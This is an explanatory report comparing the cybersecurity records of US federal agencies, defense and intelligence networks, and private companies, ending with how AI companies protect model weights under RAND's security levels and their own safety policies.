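Bitsight also saw only internet-facing systems. CISA scans agencies' internet-facing systems itself, so an agency that left one unpatched could expect a reminder. The study has no information about unpatched computers on an agency's internal network, which nobody outside the agency can see.

Even so, the directives are the best explanation for at least some of the lead, because government bodies they don't cover did badly. Bitsight's "government" category, which includes state and local governments, had high exposure to these flaws and was slow to fix them. Technology companies also had high exposure but were among the fastest to fix the flaws. Insurers, credit unions and engineering firms had fewer flaws and also fixed them quickly. Independent research has not settled how much difference the directives made. *To Patch or Not to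 Patch* (2025), an academic paper, argues that orders from CISA and the Federal Trade Commission must have had an effect on organizations, but notes that there is little data to test this.

### Flaws in an organization's own software

In Veracode's 2025 figures, by contrast, public bodies needed 315 days to fix half of the flaws in their software, compared with an average of 252. A third of the flaws remained after two years. The company analyzed 1.3 million applications across all sectors.

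The two studies can both be right, because they measured different work. Bitsight looked mostly at flaws in products that an organization runs, such as a commercial email server. The vendor has already written the patch, and the organization has to test and install it. Veracode tests the code of applications, including those written by an organization or its contractors. If an agency's own benefits application has a flaw, a programmer has to find and rewrite the faulty code, then check that payments still go out. CISA's catalog rarely covers such flaws, so they seldom have a federal deadline.

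The populations also differ. Veracode's "public sector" includes state and local bodies, which did poorly in Bitsight's study too, and it covers only organizations that use Veracode's tools. Its result therefore can't show that federal agencies fix their own software more slowly than companies do. It is better evidence about public bodies in general, and even for them the gap is modest. The full study, *Public Sector State of Software Security 2025 Report*, found that 78 percent of public bodies had "security debt", meaning flaws left open for more than a year, compared with 74 percent of all organizations.

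Both companies also sell products that address the problems they measure. Bitsight sells security ratings, and Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code. Both therefore have a reason to make the overall picture look bad, but no obvious reason to favor agencies over private companies or the reverse, so the effect on the comparison is probably small.

Veracode's *Securing the Public Sector in 2026* (2026) reports that 82 percent of organizations have security debt and that the median time to fix half of their flaws is 243 days. Although the publication is addressed to government officials, these figures cover Veracode's whole dataset of commercial, government and open-source software. The 243 days is therefore comparable to the overall figure of 252 from a year earlier, an improvement of nine days. Comparing it with the earlier government figure of 315 would wrongly suggest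 that government had sped up by 72 days. The publication also asserts that federal agencies have a worse shortage of capacity than the private sector, but it gives no separate figure for them.

### More recent patching data

Patching has become slower across all sectors since Bitsight's study. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the known exploited flaws they had in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. CyberScoop reported that these figures cover more than 13,000 organizations.

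The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with patching records and published its own analysis of them, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). In that analysis, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. The share rose even though defenders fixed more cases than ever, mainly because the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

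Abbasi concludes that more staff, tools or process cannot close the gap and that organizations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. The first claim goes too far. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), the Qualys study behind the analysis, found that 15 percent of organizations had patched by the time CISA listed a flaw. Some organizations can evidently keep up, though the figures don't show whether they have better automation, more staff or fewer machines.

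Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to fixing it, far below Verizon's 43 days and Bitsight's 174. Abbasi and Verizon probably differ because they count fixes differently. If a company patches most of its laptops within nine days but the last one on day 43, the typical laptop took nine days and the complete fix took 43. Bitsight's figure is from an earlier year and includes many organizations that have never bought a scanning tool. An agency that took 30 days would therefore look slow against Abbasi's median, fairly quick against Verizon's and extremely quick against Bitsight's.

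None of these newer figures separates federal agencies from the rest. The closest substitute is an analysis by Tenable (2025), another security company, of 17 flaws in network edge devices. Government customers took an average of 116 days to fix one flaw in Cisco firewalls, which put government among the three fastest sectors for that flaw. CISA had given federal agencies seven days to fix it, so if they were typical of government customers, they missed the deadline by more than three months on average but were still faster than most industries. Finance was the fastest sector on a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' devices, at an average of 45 days, and technology companies were the fastest on a pair of Fortinet flaws, at 172 days.

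Verizon's breach data offers a less direct comparison. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 40 percent of public administration breaches, against 31 percent overall. The shares were similar in retail (42 percent) and manufacturing (38 percent). A high share may reflect slow patching, but it can also mean that other routes were harder. Stolen logins accounted for 8 percent of public administration breaches, against 13 percent overall, and stronger login security would push attackers toward unpatched flaws. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect comparisons between industries.

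In the same report, only 23 percent of outside suppliers with missing or badly secured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts fixed the problem completely. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the cases. In February 2026, 24 of 102 civilian agencies had all of CISA's mandatory cloud settings in place. These measures are too different to rank the two groups, but both agencies and suppliers have left cloud accounts only partly secured.

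All of this data predates CISA's June 2026 directive, which set three-day deadlines for fixing the most dangerous flaws. If agencies come close to meeting those deadlines, their lead over private companies in fixing exploited flaws should grow.

### Google after 2009

Google is the usual example of a company far ahead of government in cybersecurity, but it had a serious breach first. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. It had detected the attack in December and said at least 20 other large companies had been targets. The intruders used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft didn't yet know about, then moved through the internal network. At the time, Google still relied largely on the perimeter design that OMB told agencies to abandon 12 years later.

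Google began building a replacement, an early zero trust network called BeyondCorp, in about 2011. Google's Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described it in *BeyondCorp* (2014). The company first had to build a reliable device inventory, because the gateway to its internal applications accepts only devices that Google manages and can identify.

Google moved its staff over gradually. Software on employees' computers recorded which connections the new rules would have blocked, but still let them through. Google could then fix the applications that would have failed, and switch people over once the rules would allow nearly all of their normal work. This is a more cautious version of OMB's instruction that each agency open one internal system to the internet and learn from the experience.

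In early 2017 Google also began requiring all of its staff, more than 85,000 people, to log in with security keys instead of typed codes. The company told Krebs on Security in July 2018 that it had confirmed no takeovers of employees' work accounts since then. Google had an interest in saying so, because it began selling its own keys that summer, but an attack on another company supports the claim. In 2022 hackers sent employees of several technology companies text messages with links to fake login pages. Three employees at Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, entered their passwords, but the hackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare required security keys. Twilio, a communications company that received similar messages at about the same time, was less well protected, and the hackers reached some of its customers' data.

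The dates suggest that agencies started zero trust about ten years after Google, since the order to plan for it came in May 2021. They also suggest that OMB's timetable was ambitious. Google took about six years to get from the start of BeyondCorp to security keys for everyone, even with a single chief executive, plenty of money, control of its own software and a recent theft to motivate it. OMB gave agencies two years and eight months from the publication of its strategy. At Google's pace, an agency that started in May 2021 would finish around 2027.

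Google, however, is one very unusual employer, while a government-wide target is met only when the slowest of about 100 agencies meets it. It would be fairer to compare Google with the best agency, or the slowest agency with the slowest of 100 large companies, but nobody publishes the figures needed for either comparison.

### Logins and zero trust at other companies

Most companies are far behind Google. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) found that 70 percent of employees at organizations using Okta's login software signed in with a second factor in January 2025. The figure was 87 percent in technology, 52 percent in retail and 42 percent in transportation and warehousing. Larger organizations generally had lower rates. Only 14 percent of users had a phishing-resistant method such as a security key or smart card, up from 8.6 percent a year earlier.

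Agencies look remarkably good beside these figures. By December 2014, 42 percent of their users had to log in with a smart card, and the 2015 cyber sprint raised the share using strong logins to 72 percent. Okta's customers had not reached 14 percent by January 2024. At that level of coverage, agencies were more than nine years ahead:

Comparative lag at 14 percent = before December 2014 − after January 2024 = less than minus nine years

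The federal program that took so long to meet OMB's deadline was therefore early by the standards of ordinary companies.

Okta's own data on government makes federal agencies' lead less certain. *Phishing Resistant MFA Shows Great Momentum* (Okta, 2024) reports that federal use of multifactor authentication rose seven points, to only 55 percent. A year earlier, Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2023* listed government among the lagging sectors, along with healthcare, finance and energy, and put multifactor use in the technology sector at 87 percent.

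Federal logins probably did not become weaker between 2015 and 2024. Okta counts only the logins that pass through its service, so it may miss employees who unlock government computers with smart cards. OMB's figure can err in the other direction by including people who, like OPM's employees, still opened some applications with a password. Agencies were probably well ahead of most companies at the first login of the day, but may well have been behind many of them at logins to individual applications. Liu's report excludes regulated environments, so it doesn't provide a newer federal figure that could settle the question.

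A company that decides to enforce strong logins can move even faster than agencies did in the cyber sprint. According to Okta's 2023 report, GitLab, a software company, raised its staff's use of a phishing-resistant standard to 93 percent in 48 hours. In 2024 Okta began requiring a second factor from the administrators of its customers' accounts, and all of them had one by August 2025.

Figures for zero trust at ordinary companies are much weaker. In a late 2023 survey of about 300 security leaders by the research firm Gartner, 63 percent said their organizations had fully or partly adopted a zero trust strategy. At most of those organizations, the strategy covered half or less of their systems. "Partly" could describe a company that had bought one product, so this result has the same problem as the claim that agencies were "in the high 90 percent range".

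### Three private breaches

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. That March, the makers of Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites, released a patch for a critical flaw. US-CERT warned Equifax the next day, and the company's security team told staff to install the patch within 48 hours. The instruction did not reach everyone who needed it, and a scan failed to find the vulnerable server, which ran a portal for consumer disputes.

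Hackers got in through that server in May. They found usernames and passwords stored without encryption, which let them search dozens of other databases. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but it had stopped working because the company had let a digital certificate expire. Staff noticed the theft in late July, soon after replacing the certificate. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of China's military with the attack.

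Like Equifax, federal agencies have had incomplete inventories, missed patches, failed monitoring and networks that let intruders move freely. But Equifax had a stronger financial reason than an agency to avoid these failures. In 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with regulators and consumers, whereas CISA can't fine anyone.

Seven years after the Equifax breach, Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes a large share of American medical claims, made an even simpler mistake. People could log in to its remote access portal without a second factor, although company policy required one. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, told Congress that criminals used stolen credentials to log in to the portal on February 12, 2024. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not process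 claims, and UnitedHealth paid a ransom of about $22 million. It later estimated that the breach affected around 190 million people.

OPM's second intruder had used a contractor's password in much the same way almost ten years earlier. As agencies often do, UnitedHealth blamed older technology, saying it was still modernizing the systems at Change Healthcare, which it had bought in 2022.

Even Microsoft, which sells security products to much of the government, left an old test account protected only by a password. In late 2023, hackers from the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds campaign guessed that password. The account had more access than it needed, and the hackers used it to reach the email of senior executives and security staff. Some of the stolen messages were correspondence with federal agencies, so in April 2024 CISA ordered those agencies to look for exposed passwords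 and change them.

Famous breaches don't show which sector is breached more often, because companies and agencies disclose breaches under different rules and the press covers only the largest. But the three companies made these mistakes without being subject to federal pay scales, yearly budgets or purchasing law, so those constraints can't be the main cause.

### Comparative lag by practice

The table compares the federal record with the closest private figures. A positive lag means agencies were behind. For repairing flaws, the lag is the difference in how many days each group takes to fix half of them.

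| Practice and comparison group | Government | Companies or all organizations | Comparative lag | Kind of figure | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant logins, Okta's customers | 42% of users by December 2014 | 8.6% in January 2024, 14% in January 2025 | At least 9 years ahead at 14% | Bound, from unlike counts | OMB, Liu |
| Login with a second factor on every account, Google | Some agencies not enforcing it in the cloud in June 2025 | All staff on security keys from early 2017 | More than 8 years behind | Lower bound | Homeland Security's inspector general, Krebs on Security |
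| Any second factor, technology companies | 55% in the 2024 report | 87% in the 2023 report | About a year behind, or more | Lower bound, Okta logins only | Okta |
| Critical exploited flaws with a one-week deadline, all other organizations | 53.6% fixed in time in 2023 | 34.2% | Ahead, by an unknown number of days | Measured shares | Edwards |
| Flaws in an organization's own applications, all organizations | 315 days to fix half, public bodies of all kinds | 252 days | 63 days behind | Measured, not only federal | Veracode |
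| Device inventories | 16 of 23 agencies had trouble in 2025 | No matching count | Unknown | Unknown | GAO |
| Endpoint detection | 16 of 23 agencies at 80% coverage in August 2023 | No matching count | Unknown | Unknown | GAO |
| Event logs | 3 of 23 agencies at the top tier in August 2023 | No matching count | Unknown | Unknown | GAO |
| Start of zero trust, Google | Ordered in May 2021 | Began about 2011 | About 10 years behind | Estimate from starting dates | Executive Order 14028, Ward and Beyer |
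| Zero trust coverage, typical company | 20 of 22 agencies had full plans in August 2026 | 63% "fully or partly" adopted in late 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | GAO, Gartner |

Four of the ten rows have no usable lag, including those for inventories and logs, where the federal record is among the worst. The law requires agencies to publish their failures in these areas, while a company can usually keep a poor inventory private, so the missing company figures are not evidence of good performance. The public learned about Equifax's poor inventory only because of its breach.

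Federal agencies are ahead of ordinary organizations in using smart cards and fixing exploited flaws. Government-wide orders covered both practices, and someone outside the agency could check the results. Agencies are behind technology companies, and many years behind Google. The rows with figures therefore don't support a single number for how far government is behind.

Differences within each sector are also much larger than the average difference between the sectors. In Veracode's data, the slowest and fastest public bodies were more than 230 days apart, while public bodies and the average organization were 63 days apart. An organization's past record is a better indication of how quickly it fixes its software than whether it belongs to the government.

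## Defense, intelligence and nuclear laboratory networks

If an organization's own record is the best guide to its security, a state-run AI project should be compared with the parts of government it would most resemble. Its most valuable possession would be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so foreign intelligence services would go after them as they already go after weapon designs. A benefits agency is a poor match because it has to let millions of people reach its systems over the internet, and much of what it holds interests criminals more than foreign governments.

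The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have defended such secrets against the same foreign services for decades. They investigate people's backgrounds before giving them access and keep the most sensitive data on separate networks. The Energy Department also has an AI program. They are still an imperfect match for a state-run AI project, since the Defense Department is far larger and older than any such project would be. The closest parallel may be a single CIA unit of software developers, which lost its hacking tools to a thief in 2016.

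### How the 2021 order reached secret systems

CISA's directives do not cover national security systems, which include those that handle classified information. President Biden extended Executive Order 14028 to these systems on January 19, 2022, in NSM-8, the *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (Biden, 2022). The memorandum set requirements at least as strict as those for civilian agencies and also applied them to all other Defense Department and intelligence systems.

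The memorandum gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and sets standards for the government's encryption, a role much like CISA's. The director can issue binding and emergency directives, and agencies must report breaches to the NSA. Agencies had 60 days to plan for zero trust and 180 days, until July 18, 2022, to adopt multifactor authentication and encrypt their data. The second deadline came eight months after the civilian deadline for the same two defenses, even though these systems hold some of the government's most valuable secrets.

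Agencies also had 90 days to list their national security systems. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said the new powers would give the agency "the necessary cybersecurity visibility into our most important systems", according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *President Biden signs cybersecurity national security memorandum*. This suggests that the NSA had been unable to see all of those systems, much as CISA had been unable to see all civilian devices.

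CISA grants no waivers from its directives, but NSM-8 lets the head of an agency exempt a military or intelligence system if compliance is impracticable or would harm national security. Some of this flexibility is necessary because, for instance, using a standard government login could expose a system's secret connection to the US government. The agency must explain each exemption to the NSA, describe what a breach would do, and attest that it is reducing the risk in other ways.

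The NSA can't overrule an exemption, though. If it objects, it asks the agency head to report the disagreement to the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence, depending on whose system it is. For a Defense Department system, the agency head is the defense secretary, so the same official would send and receive the report. The public can't tell how often agencies use these exemptions or how many systems met the July 2022 deadline, because the memorandum lets agencies classify their inventories and reports up to top secret.

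### Ninety-one activities by September 2027

In December 2021, Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop a zero trust strategy, which the department published in October 2022. Each of the department's components must reach a "target level" by September 30, 2027, the end of the fiscal year and three years after the civilian deadline. This requires completing 91 activities, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. The activities include splitting networks into small segments and connecting systems to central identity services.

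This list gives the department a better measure of progress than civilian agencies had. In February 2025, the zero trust office said that the department's 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. If every component has to complete all 91, that is about 740 of 5,278 activities. The 14 percent figure appears to be the latest made public.

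The strategy was 28 months old at that point, and 31 months remained:

Pace so far = 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 percentage points a month

Pace needed = 86 ÷ 31 = 2.8 percentage points a month

The department therefore had to work more than five times as fast as before. That pace is more achievable than it looks, because a count of finished activities leaves out work in progress, and one shared product can complete the same activity for many components at once. But the need for such a speedup fits poorly with officials' earlier statements. In April 2024 they described the program as on track, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Cyber Officials Detail Progress on Zero Trust Framework Roadmap*. A month later, a senior official said the department had been asked to finish before the 2027 deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD aiming to accelerate zero trust adoption schedule* (2024).

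The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs shared networks for the department, moved earlier than most. It is building Thunderdome, a set of zero trust tools that other components can use. By January 2025 Thunderdome covered 85 of the 91 activities, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025). That figure measures what the tools can do, not how many networks use them. DISA expected Thunderdome to be fully operational by fiscal year 2027, which leaves little time for components that depend on it.

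Some components put off decisions because of Thunderdome. The department's finance and accounting service told the inspector general that it was waiting to learn what DISA would offer before deciding what else it needed. Waiting was sensible, since buying the same tools twice would waste money, but it means that any delay at DISA also delays its customers. Civilian agencies had the same problem when they waited for CISA's guidance on CDM.

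The inspector general reviewed 11 of the department's 45 component plans and found that seven contained everything the law required, including those of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Smaller offices did worse. The Defense Media Activity, which produces the military's news and video, couldn't complete its plan because it didn't know what equipment it had. The National Guard Bureau sent an incomplete plan 107 days late, and the Defense Legal Services Agency sent none. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of 24 business technology programs also had no zero trust plan.

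The department had also not finished its zero trust policies for weapons and industrial equipment. The director of its zero trust office explained that constant identity checks could delay a weapon at the moment of firing. That is a good reason to design the checks carefully, but Congress had asked for these policies by September 2022, and the department's new target for weapons was December 2026.

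Identity and data labeling have been bottlenecks too, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025). The department has required a smart card to get onto its network since 2006, but a card only proves who someone is. Zero trust also requires current records of what each person may open, and the department has to make those records work across dozens of components. In November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity system, according to Mitchell's *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (2026).

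*DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports that the deadline still stood that month. DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, warned that a military command can't be expected to run a complex zero trust network without training. He also wants to automate defenses against attackers who use AI, but said the department's networks are too complicated to do this safely unless it standardizes them.

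The department as a whole is therefore unlikely to meet the target level on time, although the armed services could still meet it on their main office networks. Defense was about a decade ahead of civilian agencies in adopting card logins, but it has no such lead on zero trust, which requires years of engineering.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the breach the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that an employee had taken the data in the spring of 2016 from a network where the center developed its software. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA developer, of the theft.

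The center had neglected several basic precautions:

- Users shared administrator passwords, so a login didn't reliably identify a person.
- Nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives.
- Most of the sensitive tools were not walled off from staff who had no need for them.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.
- The network had no monitoring of users' activity and no thorough records of what happened on its servers.

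Because of the last gap, the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. Even then, the task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force wrote that if a foreign government had stolen the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The task force blamed the center's priorities. To meet urgent demands, the center had built hacking tools "at the expense of securing their own systems", and its culture had for years put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. But its network was certified and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The CIA had protected its main office network well but let teams with special missions run their own systems and largely police themselves. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure.

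Old technology and low pay therefore explain little here. The CIA already used activity monitoring on its office network, and the task force attributed the delay in extending it to "resource choices and cultural resistance". Vetting was not enough either, since the thief was an employee. The CIA had also failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about people with access to its secrets.

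The center kept the final versions of the tools in a folder called "Gold", which was better protected than other parts of the network and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder. So the center knew how to protect its finished tools, but left the source code and working documents more exposed.

It is much harder to find out what changed afterward. The task force recommended strict need-to-know access to hacking tools and separate systems for them. The review became public only because the criminal case went to trial, as Senator Ron Wyden's office explained in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. In 2020, a CIA spokesman wouldn't discuss the report with reporters and said the agency works to use "best-in-class technologies", according to SecurityWeek. His response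 doesn't establish whether the CIA carried out any of the recommendations.

Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed the failures partly on intelligence agencies' exemption from Homeland Security's directives, CPO Magazine reported. NSM-8 partly closed that gap 19 months later by letting the NSA issue similar directives. But the CIA's director could still exempt a network like the one in 2016, because the memorandum allows exemptions for intelligence systems and, separately, for systems bought for research into software flaws. The director would now have to tell the NSA, so at least one outside agency would know about the risk.

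### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Contractors run nearly all of the department's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore. Its unclassified networks follow FISMA and the civilian rules, and its classified ones follow the rules for national security systems. The inspector general's public findings below concern the unclassified networks.

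The newest results are in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), published in March. Inspectors issued 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. They made 73 recommendations, and managers at two locations rejected nine of them. The inspectors attributed some of the weak access controls to managers not identifying the risks of unnecessary access or not responding as risks changed. The public version gives no details of individual sites.

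The previous year's evaluation is more informative. Inspectors tested controls at 29 locations, including some under NNSA, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025). The department began with 63 open recommendations and closed 19 of them. Inspectors added 79 more, and the department closed three of those, leaving 120 open at the end of fiscal year 2024. An evaluation that ended in March 2023 produced 73 new and open recommendations in total, going by the figures in FCW's *Energy Department's cybersecurity program features critical weaknesses, report says* (2023). The rise doesn't prove that security got worse, because inspectors don't necessarily test the same things each year, but the department was clearly closing recommendations more slowly than inspectors issued them.

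Nine locations had many devices with missing patches or software that its makers no longer supported. At one, 58 of the 62 workstations tested had serious flaws from unsupported software. At another, inspectors found more than 510 flaws from missing patches on 15 servers in 2023. A year later, they found 660 on 18 servers, although the site had been told about the problem and had had a year to fix it. Most of the increase came from testing more servers, as the average rose only from about 34 flaws per server to 37.

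Some causes were simple. At one location, two offices each thought the other was responsible for patching, so workstations went without updates. At two sites, the tools for installing patches didn't work properly. But inspectors found accurate system inventories at four of the six sites where they checked them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator inside the department, had an effective cybersecurity program in fiscal year 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The commission is much smaller than the department and doesn't have a network of laboratories to supervise.

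Contracts are a particular weakness for the Department of Energy (DOE), which relies heavily on contractors. In 2022 GAO found that three of the seven contractors running NNSA's sites didn't believe they had to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although an NNSA directive required it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG found the wider department still had outdated contracts and policies, and no complete inventory of its information systems. The inspector general had already warned in December 2025 that the department lacked a common framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported.

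The Department of Energy did better in GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), where it received only one recommendation. GAO examined the department's plan, which was nearly complete, while the inspector general's staff scanned its machines and found many unpatched servers.

In July 2025, hackers got into some of the Department of Energy's systems, including at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the wider campaign. Its July 8 fix for related flaws was incomplete, and it didn't release emergency patches until July 20. The attacks had reached the department two days earlier, so faster patching could not have prevented the first break-ins.

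The department said the attack had affected very few systems because most of its staff used Microsoft's cloud service. This explanation is technically sound, since the flaw existed only in SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves, though the department had an interest in playing down the damage. Moving to the cloud probably protected much of the department, but the sites that had kept their own servers were at risk. The inspector general's public summary for that fiscal year doesn't mention the intrusion, so it offers no independent check on the department's account.

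### What secrecy hides

Hackers breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the controls for the whole platform. In 2023 the platform's leaders had publicly claimed a "100% success rate" in stopping intruders. The Air Force wouldn't comment, and Reuters couldn't identify the flaw, so it is unclear whether the Air Force had been slow to patch it.

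A success rate like Cloud One's can only include the attacks that somebody noticed. The CIA's cyber center could also have claimed a perfect record for a year after its tools were stolen, because it had not noticed the theft.

The public record can also make these organizations look worse than they are. If a laboratory stops a foreign spy, it usually won't disclose how, and the spy won't disclose the failure. The CIA's review is public because the theft was a disaster that ended in court. The review is good evidence of how a secret project can fail, but poor evidence of how often such projects do.

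Routine audits are less distorted, because inspectors test agencies whether or not anyone has broken in. Their main limitation is that the published ones contain little about classified networks. Agencies don't always guard those networks better than their unclassified ones. In 2016, the CIA monitored its office network but not the network that held its hacking tools. A more recent breach fits the usual expectation that classified networks are better protected. In November 2026, officials and others familiar with an intrusion at the CIA and at least two other spy agencies said that it had exposed unclassified information but no secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).

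Secrecy also removes some of the outside pressure that has made civilian agencies move faster. Public scores helped curb forged email, but nobody can publish a score for a network whose results are secret. The Energy Department's inspector general released only highlights of the 2026 governance audit and withheld *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) altogether. Withholding a list of unpatched servers is reasonable because it would help attackers, but a newer figure for the Defense Department's zero trust progress would help them very little.

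People with security clearances can apply pressure in private, and the NSA and the congressional intelligence committees may do so more than outsiders realize. But private pressure has limits. In June 2020, more than two and a half years after the CIA finished its review, Wyden was still writing to ask the director of national intelligence what he was doing about the problems.

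## The security record of AI companies

AI companies disclose little about their defenses, and no inspector general tests them every year. The three leading American companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Most of what the public knows about their security comes from the companies themselves and from a series of incidents in 2026.

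Besides customer data, these companies need to protect their model weights, training methods and research plans. The weights of a leading model may fill a terabyte or more. The model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief can remove its safeguards, although running it still takes many expensive chips. The training methods would help a rival build its own models, and the research plans would show which ideas look promising. Criminals, competitors and foreign governments all have reasons to want some of this information, and any of them could try to recruit an employee.

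An AI company's methods are harder to guard than its model weights. It can keep the weights in a few data centers, but the methods are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. A spy could pick up some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) by RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government. RAND counted 44 ways to steal them.

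### RAND's five levels

RAND had published a similar analysis of model weights two years earlier, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024). It defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
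| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, the report by Nevo and colleagues covers 38 ways to attack weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report. To reach level 3, a company should keep every copy of its weights on a few closely monitored systems and give far fewer people access to the weights. Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

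There are still no official ratings of companies on this scale. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that companies' positions are "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that does so would fall short of level 3, however secure its data centers are.

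Level 5 is further off. The first version of a proposed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. This makes RAND's 2024 scale harder to apply. If AI agents can do the work of several professionals, a $10,000 attack may soon be as dangerous as a $1 million attack was in 2024.

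### Promises and company reports

In July 2023, seven companies, including all three leaders, promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. The promise had no deadline and no measure of success. Since then, each of the three has published a safety policy that ties stronger security to more dangerous models.

Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's scale most directly. In the February 2025 version, Google recommended roughly level 2 security for future models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Google did not say which level its systems had reached.

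OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires security controls that meet its own "High" standard before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. The company has been less specific about which controls it has installed. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which staff could know about sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks, and blocked its systems from making unapproved internet connections.

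Anthropic has given more detail. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put in place more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard. One requires a second person to approve access to the model's weights, so a dishonest or hacked employee can't access them alone. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

The speed limit works because weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes:

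2 trillion bytes ÷ 1.25 billion bytes per second = 1,600 seconds

If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes a thousand times as long, about 18.5 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. The limit does not protect a training method short enough to fit in an email.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals and most insiders, but not the most capable state hackers. Days before the standard took effect, the company narrowed it to exclude employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights, though they are among the people best placed to steal them. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment about level 5 to explain why one company couldn't promise that level of security alone. This argument is reasonable for level 5, but it is a weaker justification for moving slowly on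 the lower levels.

Hardware controls are mostly still at the design stage. In 2024 OpenAI called for chips that would keep model weights encrypted until they reached an authorized processor, so that anyone who copied the files from a disk could not use them. In 2025 Anthropic and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, published work on a related design. Neither publication shows how much of either company's computing works this way.

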